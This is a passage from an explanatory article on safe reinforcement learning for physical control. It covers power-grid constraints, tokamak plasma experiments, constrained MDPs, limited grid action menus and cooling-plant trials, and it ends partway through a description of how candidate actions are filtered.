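# Safe reinforcement learning in physical control: simulators, fail-safes and limited action sets

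## How a learning agent controls a physical plant

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a rule for making decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Much of the early work used games and toy problems. Engineers have since applied the method to physical equipment, called the plant, such as data-centre cooling systems, electricity networks and the magnets that hold hot plasma inside a fusion device. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field concerned with keeping the plant within its limits while the agent learns and after it goes into service. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control*, trace the definition of the term to 2015 and its first use on power systems to a 2020 study of electric-vehicle charging.

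### The loop

In a plant that cools a data centre, for example, the agent reads the water temperatures, pressures, weather and heat coming off the servers every few minutes. It then sends a command, perhaps a new chilled-water setpoint, the target temperature that a simpler local controller tracks. The plant responds, and the agent receives a reward, such as the negative of the electricity consumption. The cycle then repeats. The policy is the rule that turns measurements into commands. In current systems it is usually a neural network, which training adjusts so that commands with good long-run results become more likely.

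The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process, which has five parts, (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states the plant can be in. A is the action set, all the commands the agent is able to give. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the plant moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward for that step is r(s, a), and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy π with the largest value of

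J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E stands for the average over all the runs that the policy could produce. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a real plant this is a demanding assumption, because the measurements would have to capture everything about the past that still matters, including wear and heat in places without a sensor.

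The agent rarely knows P. Most power-system studies use model-free algorithms, which learn from experience alone, without estimating P. To collect that experience the agent has to explore, which in practice means adding randomness to its choices. In one common scheme, the agent picks a random action a small fraction of the time. Yu and colleagues point out that most exploration methods ignore how risky an action is.

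### The grid as a plant

The power grid is the largest plant in this field and has the most limits to respect. Storage is still small relative to demand, so generators must produce electricity at the moment customers use it. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), a staff guide from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), explains that surplus generation raises the frequency of the alternating current and a shortage lowers it. The nominal frequency is 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe. Large deviations cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades. At very low frequency, automatic devices cut off groups of customers to save the rest of the system, a process called load shedding.

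Frequency is the same across an interconnected grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the power flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields in equipment without doing useful work. Reactive power does not travel far, so a shortage must be corrected nearby, for example with a generator or a bank of capacitors. Voltage can collapse uncontrollably if it falls too low and arc through insulation if it rises too high.

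Lines also have thermal limits. The heat in a line grows with the square of the current, and a hot line stretches and sags, so it may touch a tree and short-circuit. Operators therefore give each line a continuous rating and higher emergency ratings that apply for a few hours. Line loading is the flow divided by the limit, so a value above 1 is an overload. Power spreads over every available path, so operators can't send it down a chosen line, and a change that relieves one line adds flow to others.

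Because equipment fails without warning, grid operators follow the N-1 criterion, which requires that the grid always be able to lose its most important generator or line and stay within emergency limits. After a failure, operators have at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state where it could withstand another.

Several layers of control share this work. The middle four time frames below come from the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) by NERC, which writes North America's mandatory reliability standards.

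| Layer | Time frame | What acts |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds to seconds | Relays detect a fault and open circuit breakers |
| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | Spinning machines give up stored energy and slow the fall in frequency |
| Primary control | 10–60 seconds | Governors on generators raise or lower output without any outside signal |
| Secondary control | 1–10 minutes | Central software adjusts generators to bring frequency back to nominal |
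| Tertiary control | 10 minutes to hours | Operators put reserves in place for the next disturbance |
| Operations planning | A day to a year ahead | Planners schedule generation and check that the system can run within its limits |

Control-room systems typically collect measurements every two to six seconds. A central agent that reschedules generators or vehicle charging operates on the timescales in the lower half of this table, and the fastest layers will often have acted before it receives its next reading.

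Load management changes when or how much electricity customers use, and it has become more valuable as solar power has grown. FERC reproduces a curve from California's grid operator that shows other sources having to add about 13,000 megawatts in three hours as the sun sets. Moving car charging to midday makes that increase less steep. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes virtual power plants, software that coordinates thousands or millions of cars, thermostats, batteries and rooftop panels. It cites a US Department of Energy projection that they could meet 10–20% of peak demand by 2030. Data centres can also help by delaying computing jobs or moving them to another site. Unlike emergency load shedding, all of these changes are arranged in advance.

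### Why the errors cannot happen on live equipment

A single badly timed command can bring down a large part of a power grid, as happened under human control in 2006. On the evening of 4 November, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a double-circuit 380-kilovolt line. It had planned the disconnection with its neighbours for the early hours of the next day, then moved it forward and told them late. According to the *Final Report* by UCTE, the association of continental European grid operators, the network met the security standards until then. Afterwards it no longer met the N-1 criterion, and the flow on another line was so close to its protection setting that a small change set off a cascade of disconnections. The European grid split into three parts. Frequency in the western part dropped sharply, and more than 15 million households lost power. Operators restored normal conditions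 in under two hours.

Most switching mistakes do far less harm because the N-1 margin absorbs them, but that evening the margin was already thin. An untrained agent with line switches in its action set would issue such commands at random, regardless of the margin, and would keep doing so for a long time. Yu and colleagues put training runs at up to millions of steps. At one decision every five minutes, a million steps would take nine and a half years.

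A trained agent also has little room for small errors. In *3 Questions* (Zewe, 2026), Priya Donti, who studies grid optimisation at MIT, says that readers can usually correct a slightly wrong sentence from a chatbot, but a mistake of the same size in running a grid can cause a large blackout. Training on real equipment is therefore rare. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, find it mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management, while grid studies rely on simulation.

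### Penalties in the reward

Many studies subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever a temperature or line loading crosses its limit. This discourages harmful actions but leaves all of them available to the agent.

Because J(π) is an average, an agent that maximizes it may accept a rare violation in exchange for a small, regular gain. Suppose a command saves energy worth 1 unit of reward but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a violation with a penalty of 1,000. The expected penalty is only 0.1, so the agent does better on average by taking the risk every time. Raising the penalty to 100,000 brings the expected penalty to 10, which outweighs the gain, but this deters the agent only if its estimate of the risk is right, and an event that rare may never have come up in training. Delay weakens the penalty further. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 that comes 500 steps after the command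 is discounted to less than 7 when the agent chooses the command.

The agent also has to incur a penalty before it can learn from it. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, tested penalties in a physics simulator on four tasks in which an agent steers a ball or a spaceship inside a bounded region. They penalised the agent for coming near the boundary, tried six widths for the penalty zone, and ran each setting ten times. In every setting, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation, and the best width differed from task to task without any pattern. In the spaceship tasks, the penalty also reduced the agent's overall returns. The penalties were on the same scale as the reward for success, so the experiment doesn't show what far larger ones would have done. Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep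 Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, write that a small penalty weight lets voltage violations persist, while an excessively large one makes the agent overcautious and restricts its exploration.

Sometimes no penalty weight gives the right answer. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes a small example in which x lies between 0° and 90°, and the goal is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. The solution is 30°. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c·sin x, where c is the penalty's weight. If c is below 1, the minimum is at 90°, far over the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0°, which is safe but gives the worst possible result on the objective. If c is exactly 1, 0° and 90° tie for the minimum, so no value of c produces 30°.

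The penalty in the example applies to the whole quantity, including the part below the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical methods that penalise only the excess, and such a method would succeed here, giving 30° once the penalty's weight passes about 1.7. A designer who penalises only overloads therefore avoids this problem, but still faces the rare event, the delayed harm and the need to learn from violations. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, likewise finds that penalties provide no hard guarantee at each decision step.

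### Action constraints and state constraints

If the reward cannot guarantee a limit, something else has to enforce it, and how well that can work depends on what the limit applies to. For example, a battery on a street with many rooftop solar panels might be able to deliver at most 100 kilowatts. If the agent commands 150, one line of software cuts the command to 100 before it reaches the battery. This limit on the command itself is called an action constraint. It holds exactly every time, whatever the agent has learned, and the software needs no information about the street.

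The network company also wants the voltage at every house to stay within 5% of its nominal value. This is a state constraint, a limit on what the plant does. The voltage depends on the battery, the sun, the neighbours' ovens and cars, and the wiring. Discharging at 60 kilowatts is within the battery's rating, but while it may hold the voltage up on a winter evening, it may push it over the limit at noon on a sunny day. To enforce the voltage limit in advance, someone has to predict how the street will respond, and errors in that prediction make the enforcement less reliable.

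Akter and Nazaripouya build their voltage controller around this division. Their software scales each battery command to the device's permitted range without considering the network. To keep voltages within limits during training, it runs every proposed action through a power-flow simulation and corrects the action if the simulation shows a violation. In their experiments, the same simulation software also stands in for the real network, so the check is free of the modelling error it would have on an actual street.

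Some state constraints are nearly as easy to enforce as action constraints. For example, simple arithmetic can predict a battery's charge in five minutes well from its current charge and the power flowing in or out. Voltages and line loadings across a network are much harder to keep within limits, because they respond nonlinearly to everything connected to the network. Su and colleagues call the search for actions that keep the next state safe the primary challenge in training safe reinforcement learning for power systems. They add that most grid limits must hold at every instant. A constrained Markov decision process caps the expected total of violations, so a policy can meet that cap even while a line is overloaded.

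The 2006 blackout arose from the state of the grid after the line was opened, rather than from the action itself. The equipment could open the line and the operator was entitled to open it, but the resulting power flows were dangerous, and E.ON Netz had not properly checked them beforehand.

### Five positions on where safety should rest

Engineers have proposed five main ways to keep a plant safe under a learning agent's control. The first is to train the agent in a simulator so accurate that it makes its mistakes there and is already competent when it starts controlling the plant. The second is to limit what the agent can command, so that even its worst choice does only tolerable harm. The third is to keep independent protection and a simpler fallback controller ready to act whatever the agent does. The fourth is to check every decision against a model before it takes effect, for instance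 with a safety filter that replaces dangerous actions, or to prove in advance that the policy stays within limits. The fifth is to let the agent advise and leave the decision to a person. Most real systems combine several of these measures, but engineers disagree about which one must keep the plant safe when the others fail.

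## First position: train the agent in an accurate simulator

Engineers who rely on the simulator for safety do so because mistakes there waste only computing time. An agent can overload a simulated power line or lose control of a simulated plasma thousands of times, and training uses each failure to improve its policy. If the simulator responds to commands as the plant does, and training covers the plant's operating conditions, the finished policy should need no correction on the hardware. It can then command the equipment directly, which matters most in fast plants, where there is little time to check a command before it takes effect.

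The best evidence for this position comes from nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose from their atoms. A vertically stretched plasma keeps its heat better, but it tends to drift up or down, faster and faster, until it hits the wall, so the coils must keep pushing it back. Conventionally, engineers calculate the coil currents in advance and add separate feedback loops for the plasma's position, current and shape. They have to repeat much of this work for each new shape.

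### The 2022 experiment on TCV

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced these loops with a single neural network. The team, from the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, used the Center's research tokamak, TCV, whose vessel is 1.5 metres high and about half a metre wide.

Their simulator treats the coils and the metal vessel as electrical circuits. Voltages from the power supplies drive currents in the coils, and changing currents induce further currents in the vessel wall and the plasma. The simulator assumes that the forces inside the plasma balance at every moment:

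J × B = ∇p

Here J is the density of the electric current in the plasma, B is the magnetic field, and ∇p is the pressure gradient that pushes the plasma outwards. A further equation tracks the total plasma current. The simulator derives the internal profiles from the total current and two adjustable numbers, one for the pressure and one for how strongly the current concentrates at the centre. It doesn't calculate how heat and current spread through the plasma, and this simplification makes it fast enough for training.

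The team then modelled the hardware between the agent and the plasma. The agent receives 92 magnetic and electrical measurements, which on the real machine arrive slightly late and with noise, so the team estimated the delay and noise from TCV recordings and added both to the simulated signals. They also gave the simulated power supplies a delay, a fixed voltage error and a second error that varied randomly between runs.

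Nobody knows the exact state of the plasma in a coming experiment, so the team also varied the plasma itself. This technique is called parameter variation or domain randomisation. Before each simulated run, the program drew new values for the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure and the concentration of its current, from ranges that the team had found in past experiments. It kept the values constant during the run and hid them from the agent, which therefore had to find a policy that worked for all of them. If ξ stands for the drawn values and J(π, ξ) for the total reward of policy π on a plasma with those values, training looks for the policy with the largest

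E_ξ[ J(π, ξ) ]

The score is an average over the draws, so a policy can score well while handling a rare combination of values badly. Conditions outside the ranges don't affect the score.

To keep the agent within operating limits, such as the maximum coil current, the team stopped a simulated run as soon as it crossed one and gave the agent a large negative reward. Two of the usual weaknesses of penalties matter less here. The agent had to break the limits to learn from them, but in simulation it could do so as often as it needed. The delay between an action and its penalty was also a small problem, because a wrong voltage affects the plasma within milliseconds. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a millisecond, the agent looked roughly ten milliseconds ahead.

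The researchers also knew that their simulator was poor in some conditions, so they used rewards and early stops to keep the agent out of them, a method they call learned-region avoidance. For example, TCV's power supplies can stick at zero output when a coil's current reverses direction and the controller commands too little voltage. The team penalized coil currents near zero, and the agent learned to raise the voltage during reversals, which prevented sticking on the real machine. The method only works for faults that engineers already know about, because they have to mark the region to avoid.

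Training ran on 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel and usually took one to three days. A large network, called the critic, estimated future rewards and was used only during training. A separate policy network was small enough to compute its commands in 50 microseconds, half of TCV's control cycle.

In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed over at a set time. From then on the network alone set the voltages of all 19 control coils, 10,000 times a second. The team didn't adjust the network after training. It considered errors of up to 5 kiloamperes in plasma current and 2 centimetres in shape reasonable, and the typical errors (root mean square) were smaller in every experiment:

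| Experiment | Error in plasma current (kA) | Error in shape (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence: raise the current, stretch and move the plasma, shut down | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Strongly stretched, very unstable plasma | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape planned for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Reversed D-shape ("negative triangularity") | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several points | 0.50 | 0.65 |

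The plasma current in the basic sequence reached 150 kiloamperes, so an error of 0.62 kiloamperes is less than 1%. The network also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds. These are strong results for a policy that had never acted on the real machine. But Degrave and colleagues write that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, which are sudden losses of the plasma that can damage a large tokamak. For machines that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock. They therefore rely on the simulator for good control, but not as the only protection for a vulnerable machine.

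### Later experiments on TCV and DIII-D

The 2022 controllers left small lasting errors in some quantities, and each new task required a long training run. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) addressed both problems in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*. They gave the agent its present and accumulated errors as inputs, much as in conventional controllers, and started training on some new tasks from an existing policy. With a redesigned reward, shape accuracy in simulation improved by up to 65%, and training became at least three times faster. New experiments on TCV supported the simulated results. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system that does this kind of design work autonomously. In tokamak control, it beat its baseline on survival but not on precision over the full run.

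Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) repeated the approach on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, where their network controlled 18 coils 4,000 times a second. It also worked from the first experiment without retuning, but the quality of its control depended closely on the training conditions. In the first set of simulations, the plasma cooled during each run, so the agent trained mostly at low pressure, and on the real machine its errors grew as the pressure rose. In one experiment with more heating than the reference case, the network kept the centre of the plasma in place but supplied 15% less total coil current, and the plasma's outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall.

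For the second set, the researchers used measured temperature and density profiles, scaled them by a random factor and held them constant through each run. The new controllers kept the shape within about 1.5 centimetres of target and the centre within 1 centimetre at every pressure tested. The vertical position of the X-point, where the magnetic field lines at the plasma's edge cross, was still off by around 4 centimetres. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this error to the distribution of current near the edge, which the training had not controlled. They conclude that a policy can be expected to work only within the range it was trained on, and suggest that a power plant treat anything outside that range as a failure and activate machine protection.

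For some parts of plasma physics, no simulator is fast enough for training. An example is the tearing instability, in which the magnetic surfaces that hold the plasma break, often causing a disruption. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained an agent on a neural network that had learned from experimental data to predict the plasma's pressure and the likelihood of tearing. The agent set the total power of the heating beams and one aspect of the plasma's shape. Its reward depended on the predictions for 25 milliseconds later:

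R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

β is the normalised pressure, which should be high, T is the predicted likelihood of tearing, and k is a threshold that the researchers choose. They tried three thresholds on DIII-D, with one experiment for each. With k at 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma stayed free of disruptive instability to the planned end of its main phase. With k at 0.2, the most cautious setting, the experiment failed. The prediction model could foresee the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the agent tried to cut the beam power, but the power was already at a minimum that the operators had set for another reason. The training had left this minimum out, so the agent had never learned to keep some power in reserve. An accurate model of the plasma was therefore not enough. The simulator also has to include the limits that the surrounding control system places on the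 agent's commands.

### Learning offline to design a shutdown

The network can also help plan an experiment without taking part in live control. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning in this way to plan the ramp-down, the phase in which operators reduce the plasma current to end an experiment. Ramp-downs push the plasma towards several instabilities at once, and existing simulators model them poorly. Higher currents increase the risk. At JET, a large European tokamak, raising the current by about 15% increased the share of experiments ending in disruption from around 20% to around 50%.

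The team built a simulator that combines equations for the plasma's energy and density with neural networks for the parts that physics describes less well. They trained it on 311 past ramp-downs, only five of which came from the high-performance conditions they wanted to handle. It could simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs a second on one processor. An agent trained in the simulator learned to bring down the current and stored energy quickly while staying within limits on density, pressure and stability. This training produced a schedule for the current, the plasma's shape and the beam power, which the researchers entered by hand into TCV's existing control system.

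Wang and colleagues think this use of reinforcement learning is easier to apply to safety-critical machines than real-time control. Engineers can inspect a finished schedule, simulate it with different faults and reject it before the experiment begins, whereas a live policy may respond to measurements that nobody has tested it on. But a fixed schedule cannot react to surprises, so the team suggests real-time adjustments or a library of alternative schedules as future work.

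The experiments also showed that control can fail when training leaves out a source of variation. In shot 81751, the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan, the vertical instability grew about ten times faster than the schedule allowed for, and the plasma was lost. The researchers then added random gap errors to the training runs, and the agent chose a schedule that kept the plasma closer to the outer wall, which helps to stabilise it. A later shot had similar gap errors without the same jump in instability.

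All five high-performance shots after this change ended at low current and stored energy. Two of them started from a current 20% higher than before, for which TCV had no earlier ramp-down data, and one of them succeeded even though a heating beam failed. The experiment had only nine shots, and the team urges caution about the statistics. It also notes that the schedules were fairly simple and that a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar ones. If so, the success was due mostly to the simulator. That supports this position but makes reinforcement learning the less important part of it.

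Researchers at TCV could accept losing a plasma in shot 81751 and use the result to correct the training. Grid operators cannot test a policy this way, so they depend far more on getting the simulator and the training range right beforehand.

### What a grid simulator computes

Much of the research on learned grid control uses Grid2Op, a simulation framework from the French transmission operator RTE. One step usually stands for five minutes, according to the Grid2Op documentation. In each step, the software does the following:

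1. It reads the next values for consumption and planned generation from a prepared time series, in which supply and demand already balance.
2. It applies the agent's changes to generators and batteries and checks that the equipment can physically make them. If it can't, the run ends.
3. It applies the agent's switching of lines and substation connections, together with any maintenance outages, and solves the power-flow equations. These give the voltages across the grid and the flow on every line. If the equations have no solution, the run ends.
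4. It compares each flow with the line's limit. It disconnects any line that is too far over its limit, or has been over it for too long, and solves the equations again without that line. The shifted power may overload other lines, so the software repeats this check until no more lines drop out.
5. It returns the new state to the agent, including the loading of every line, how long each has been overloaded, and how long the agent must wait before switching the same equipment again.

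The fourth item lets the simulator reproduce a cascade like the one that split the European grid in 2006, and an agent can cause thousands of them during training. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports that control by simple rules often ends in such cascades on a widely used test grid with 59 lines and 37 loads. In its usual form, however, the simulator calculates one steady state per step and leaves out the seconds in between.

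### Learned emergency load shedding

Some emergencies happen entirely within those seconds. After a short circuit, the voltage in an area sometimes stays low for several seconds even though the fault has gone. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes this mainly to air-conditioner motors that stall during the fault. The usual remedy is to shed load quickly. Substation relays do this in steps when the local voltage falls below a threshold, but they don't coordinate with one another and often disconnect more customers than necessary. People are too slow to do it better. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2021), a US government research centre, notes that some control-room tools described as real-time lag events by five to fifteen minutes.

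Researchers at the laboratory, with colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, trained agents to decide how much load to shed and where. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems*, used an artificial model of the Texas grid with more than 3,000 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They combined various operating conditions with faults that differed in location and duration to produce 14,000 training scenarios. They first trained a separate policy for each of three large population centres, then concentrated on the scenarios that these policies handled badly. Finally, they trained the three policies together, because a fault near a boundary can lower the voltage in two areas.

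The team tested the trained agents on 56,000 scenarios not used in training. On average, the agents shed 26% less load than the conventional relays, and they achieved a higher total reward in 99.7% of scenarios, all but about 170. Huang and colleagues accept that no learned policy can cover every extreme case, so they keep the relays as a backup with a longer delay. They also include the relays in the simulator so that the agents learn to work alongside them.

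The project's final report, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), describes further tests on a 20,000-bus model, with models and data from PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States. Response was about 20% faster than with current industrial practice. The real data made the scenarios more realistic, but a model still simulated the grid's response to the agent's commands. The tests therefore provide a different kind of evidence from those on TCV and DIII-D, where the trained agents were tested on the plant itself.

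### Training with a limit on cost

A policy that acts without correction has to learn the plant's limits during training, and a hand-chosen penalty is an unreliable way to teach them. The constrained Markov decision process offers a more systematic one. It adds a cost c(s, a) to the ordinary decision process, for example 1 for every step with an overloaded line, and a limit d on the expected total. The problem is then to

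maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ d

The most common way to solve it is Lagrangian training, which combines the two quantities into one:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ ( J_C(π) − d ), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ works as a price on violations. Training alternates between two updates. It improves the policy with λ held fixed, and then it adjusts the price:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η ( J_C(π) − d ) )

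where η is a small step size. If the policy's cost is above the limit, the price rises and the agent becomes more careful. If the cost is below the limit, the price falls. The engineer chooses a limit with a physical meaning, such as a number of overloaded minutes, and training finds the penalty weight.

Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, applied a version of this method to a standard 39-bus test grid. They wanted to satisfy a rule that requires voltage to return to 80% of nominal within 0.33 seconds after a fault ends, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds. They doubled λ after any round of training in which a simulated run broke the rule, and halved it otherwise. For comparison, they trained a second policy without the constraint. Its reward included a penalty of 1,000 if voltage was still too low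 four seconds after the fault, and smaller deductions for earlier shortfalls.

When a fault was tested at a location used in training, the comparison policy missed the half-second deadline at three of the four monitored buses, while the constrained policy met the rule at all four. The constrained policy also did better after a fault at a new location. These tests cover only two faults on a small grid, but they suggest that a policy can learn a limit from an explicit constraint after failing to learn it from a penalty.

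The weakness of the method is that J_C is an average. Suppose a grid operator allows an average of one overloaded five-minute step per day, with no discounting. A policy causes no overloads on 99 days out of 100. On the hundredth day, which is very hot, it leaves a line overloaded for 80 steps, or six hours and forty minutes. The policy averages 80 ÷ 100 = 0.8 overloaded steps per day, so it satisfies the constraint, although the one overload lasts longer than the few hours for which emergency ratings typically apply. Because the average is below the limit, Lagrangian training would also lower the penalty on violations.

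Constraining only the average can sometimes make violations the best choice. In the cosine example by Ramirez and colleagues, the lowest cos x that respected the limit on sin x was about 0.87, at 30°. Suppose instead that only the average of sin x has to stay at or below 0.5. A policy that picks 0° half the time and 90° the other half meets this limit exactly and lowers the average cos x to 0.5, but it breaks the original limit whenever it picks 90°.

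Su and colleagues find that Lagrangian training is the most widely used safe reinforcement learning method for power systems, because it can handle many kinds of constraint. They also warn that it cannot guarantee that a policy will always obey the constraints, and that policies may oscillate around the limit. A stricter formulation they describe requires the total cost to stay below a threshold with a given probability. A policy that exceeded the threshold on one day in a hundred would fail this requirement if the probability were set at 99.9%.

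An engineer could also set d to zero, but this would not guarantee that the trained policy never causes a violation. Since the cost is never negative, a true average of zero would mean that violations have no chance of occurring, but training only estimates the average from a limited number of simulated runs. A policy that causes a violation on 3 days in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 simulated days without one. On a grid that operates all year, that policy would cause about one violation a year, even if the simulator were perfect.

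## Second position: limit what the agent can command

A policy that causes trouble on three days in a thousand is far less dangerous if none of the commands available to it can do serious harm. Engineers who take this view limit the action set before training. They decide which commands the plant can tolerate and build the control interface so that the agent can send no others. The limits then hold however well or badly the agent is trained, and even when it receives a faulty measurement. They are also easy to inspect. An engineer can read a list of permitted temperatures in a minute, but cannot tell from a neural network's weights how it will behave on an unusual day.

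Tight limits can make a simulator unnecessary. If the plant can tolerate every available command, it can also tolerate random exploration, so the agent can learn on the real equipment. DeepMind and Trane, which supplies building management systems, trained an agent this way on two working cooling plants.

### How engineers restrict commands

The simplest limit is a range. In one of those plants, the agent could command a chiller to supply water only between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C). A rate limit restricts how fast a command can change. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) provides test problems for power-grid agents, built on the Grid2Op simulator, that limit how much generators can raise or lower their output between steps.

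Engineers can also limit when the agent acts. In one RL2Grid set-up, the agent gives commands only while some line carries more than 95% of its limit. At other times, a fixed rule either leaves the grid alone or returns one substation per step to its original layout, because operators prefer that layout in normal conditions.

Masking removes commands that make no sense in the plant's current operating mode. In cold weather, for example, some cooling plants can chill their water without running the compressors (free cooling), and the settings for compressor cooling then have no purpose. Pruning removes combinations of commands that break a rule. If a rule requires one pump for every running chiller, the software never has to consider running three chillers with only one or two pumps.

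For some plants, engineers go further and limit the agent to a short list of actions that they have studied beforehand. This is the usual approach to topology actions on a power grid, because the full list is enormous.

### Choosing a menu of grid actions

A typical simulated substation has two metal bars, called busbars. Each line, generator and load connects to one of them, and everything on the same bar is joined electrically. Moving some connections to the other bar reroutes power and can relieve an overloaded line. This costs almost nothing because it only requires operating a few switches.

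Marchesini and colleagues give the example of a substation with two generators, one load and four lines, and count 55 possible configurations. The calculation is short:

1. Each of the 7 elements can be on either bar, which makes 2⁷ = 128 arrangements.
2. Exchanging the two bars changes nothing electrically, so only 64 arrangements are different.
3. Some of these put generators or loads on a bar without any line, which cuts them off from the grid. With three generators and loads, there are 2³ − 1 = 7 such arrangements, leaving 57.

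The general formula, for n elements of which m are generators or loads, is

2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2ᵐ + 1

*PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022) gives the formula in this form. Marchesini and colleagues cite that paper but write the last term as −1, which is why they get 55. The slip makes no practical difference, because the number roughly doubles with every added element. A substation with 12 lines, 4 generators and 1 load has 2¹⁶ − 2⁵ + 1 = 65,505 configurations. It accounts for more than nine-tenths of the roughly 70,000 switching actions on a test grid with 36 substations, counting only changes to one substation at a time. Real substations offer fewer options, since operators cannot connect every element to every bar.

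An agent that explores 70,000 actions at random will rarely find a useful one. Marchesini and colleagues therefore drew actions at random, simulated them for 72 hours on a computer cluster, and ranked them by how long the grid kept running with each. The agent receives only the top-ranked actions. On the smallest grid, the easier version of the task has 50 actions and the harder version has 209. Chauhan and colleagues also used simulations to select 240 actions for the 36-substation grid, and dropped two others because they would have split the grid into separate parts. Rival agents in the same competition chose from sets of about 200 to 1,500 actions.

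A limited action set can leave out the action that an emergency requires. Chauhan and colleagues did not let their agent change the output of generators (redispatch) because doing so is expensive. In one simulated week in March, their agent kept the grid running for 96% of the time and then failed, while a competitor that could also redispatch generators got through the whole week. The agents also failed in several winter scenarios, which Chauhan and colleagues think required load shedding or voltage control. Neither action was available in the competition.

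Ranking actions one by one can also discard an action that only helps in combination with others. In critical situations, the agent built by Chauhan and colleagues often changed three to five substations in succession. An action that is useful only as the third step of such a series could do badly when tested alone and be left out of the action set.

These menus are also weaker protection than a range of water temperatures. The simulated grid usually survived a highly ranked action, but that action may still do harm in some states. The ranking also depends on the simulator, so any error in the simulated grid affects the choice of menu. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2021) warn in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* that in an emergency a learned policy may pick actions that break the constraints and make the overloads worse. In their agent, which won both tracks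 of a 2020 competition, the policy only proposes a set of candidate actions, and a planning program searches among them.

### The DeepMind and Trane cooling trials

Cooling plants are easier to protect by limiting commands, because most of their settings have a range that is tolerable in nearly all conditions. In a large building, chillers cool water, pumps circulate it, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. A rule-based program normally decides which machines run and sends setpoints to local controllers. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that made these decisions at two sites, a university campus and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

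Every five minutes, the agent received 50 measurements and chose values for 12 commands. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. At one of the sites, the commands had these ranges:

| Command | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Water temperature at each of three chillers (three commands) | 40–52°F |
| Number of chillers running with compressors | 0–3 |
| Number of cooling towers | 1–3 |
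| Cooling-tower water temperature | 40–100°F |
| Water flow between chillers and towers | 700–5,400 gallons a minute |
| Number of pumps for that flow | 1–3 |
| Pressure difference in the chilled-water pipes | 12.5–20 psi |
| Number of chilled-water pumps | 1–3 |
| Number of chillers in free cooling | 0–3 |
| Water temperature in free cooling | 42–52°F |

The team and the building managers added 59 action constraints and 24 state constraints, such as a maximum temperature for the water supply. The agent chose each command in four steps:

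1. **Build candidates.** Seven of the commands are continuous. With four values for each, and every option for the five whole-number commands, there are about 7 million combinations. The software built them up one command at a time and dropped any that broke an action constraint. This left about 100,000, most of them close to the current settings.
2. **Predict the results.** Ten neural networks estimated the energy use of each candidate over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each constrained measurement would reach. The networks had the same design but started from different random weights and saw the data in a different order.
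3. **Discard risky candidates.** For an upper limit u, a candidate stayed in only if μ + ασ ≤ u, where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and α was set to 1.
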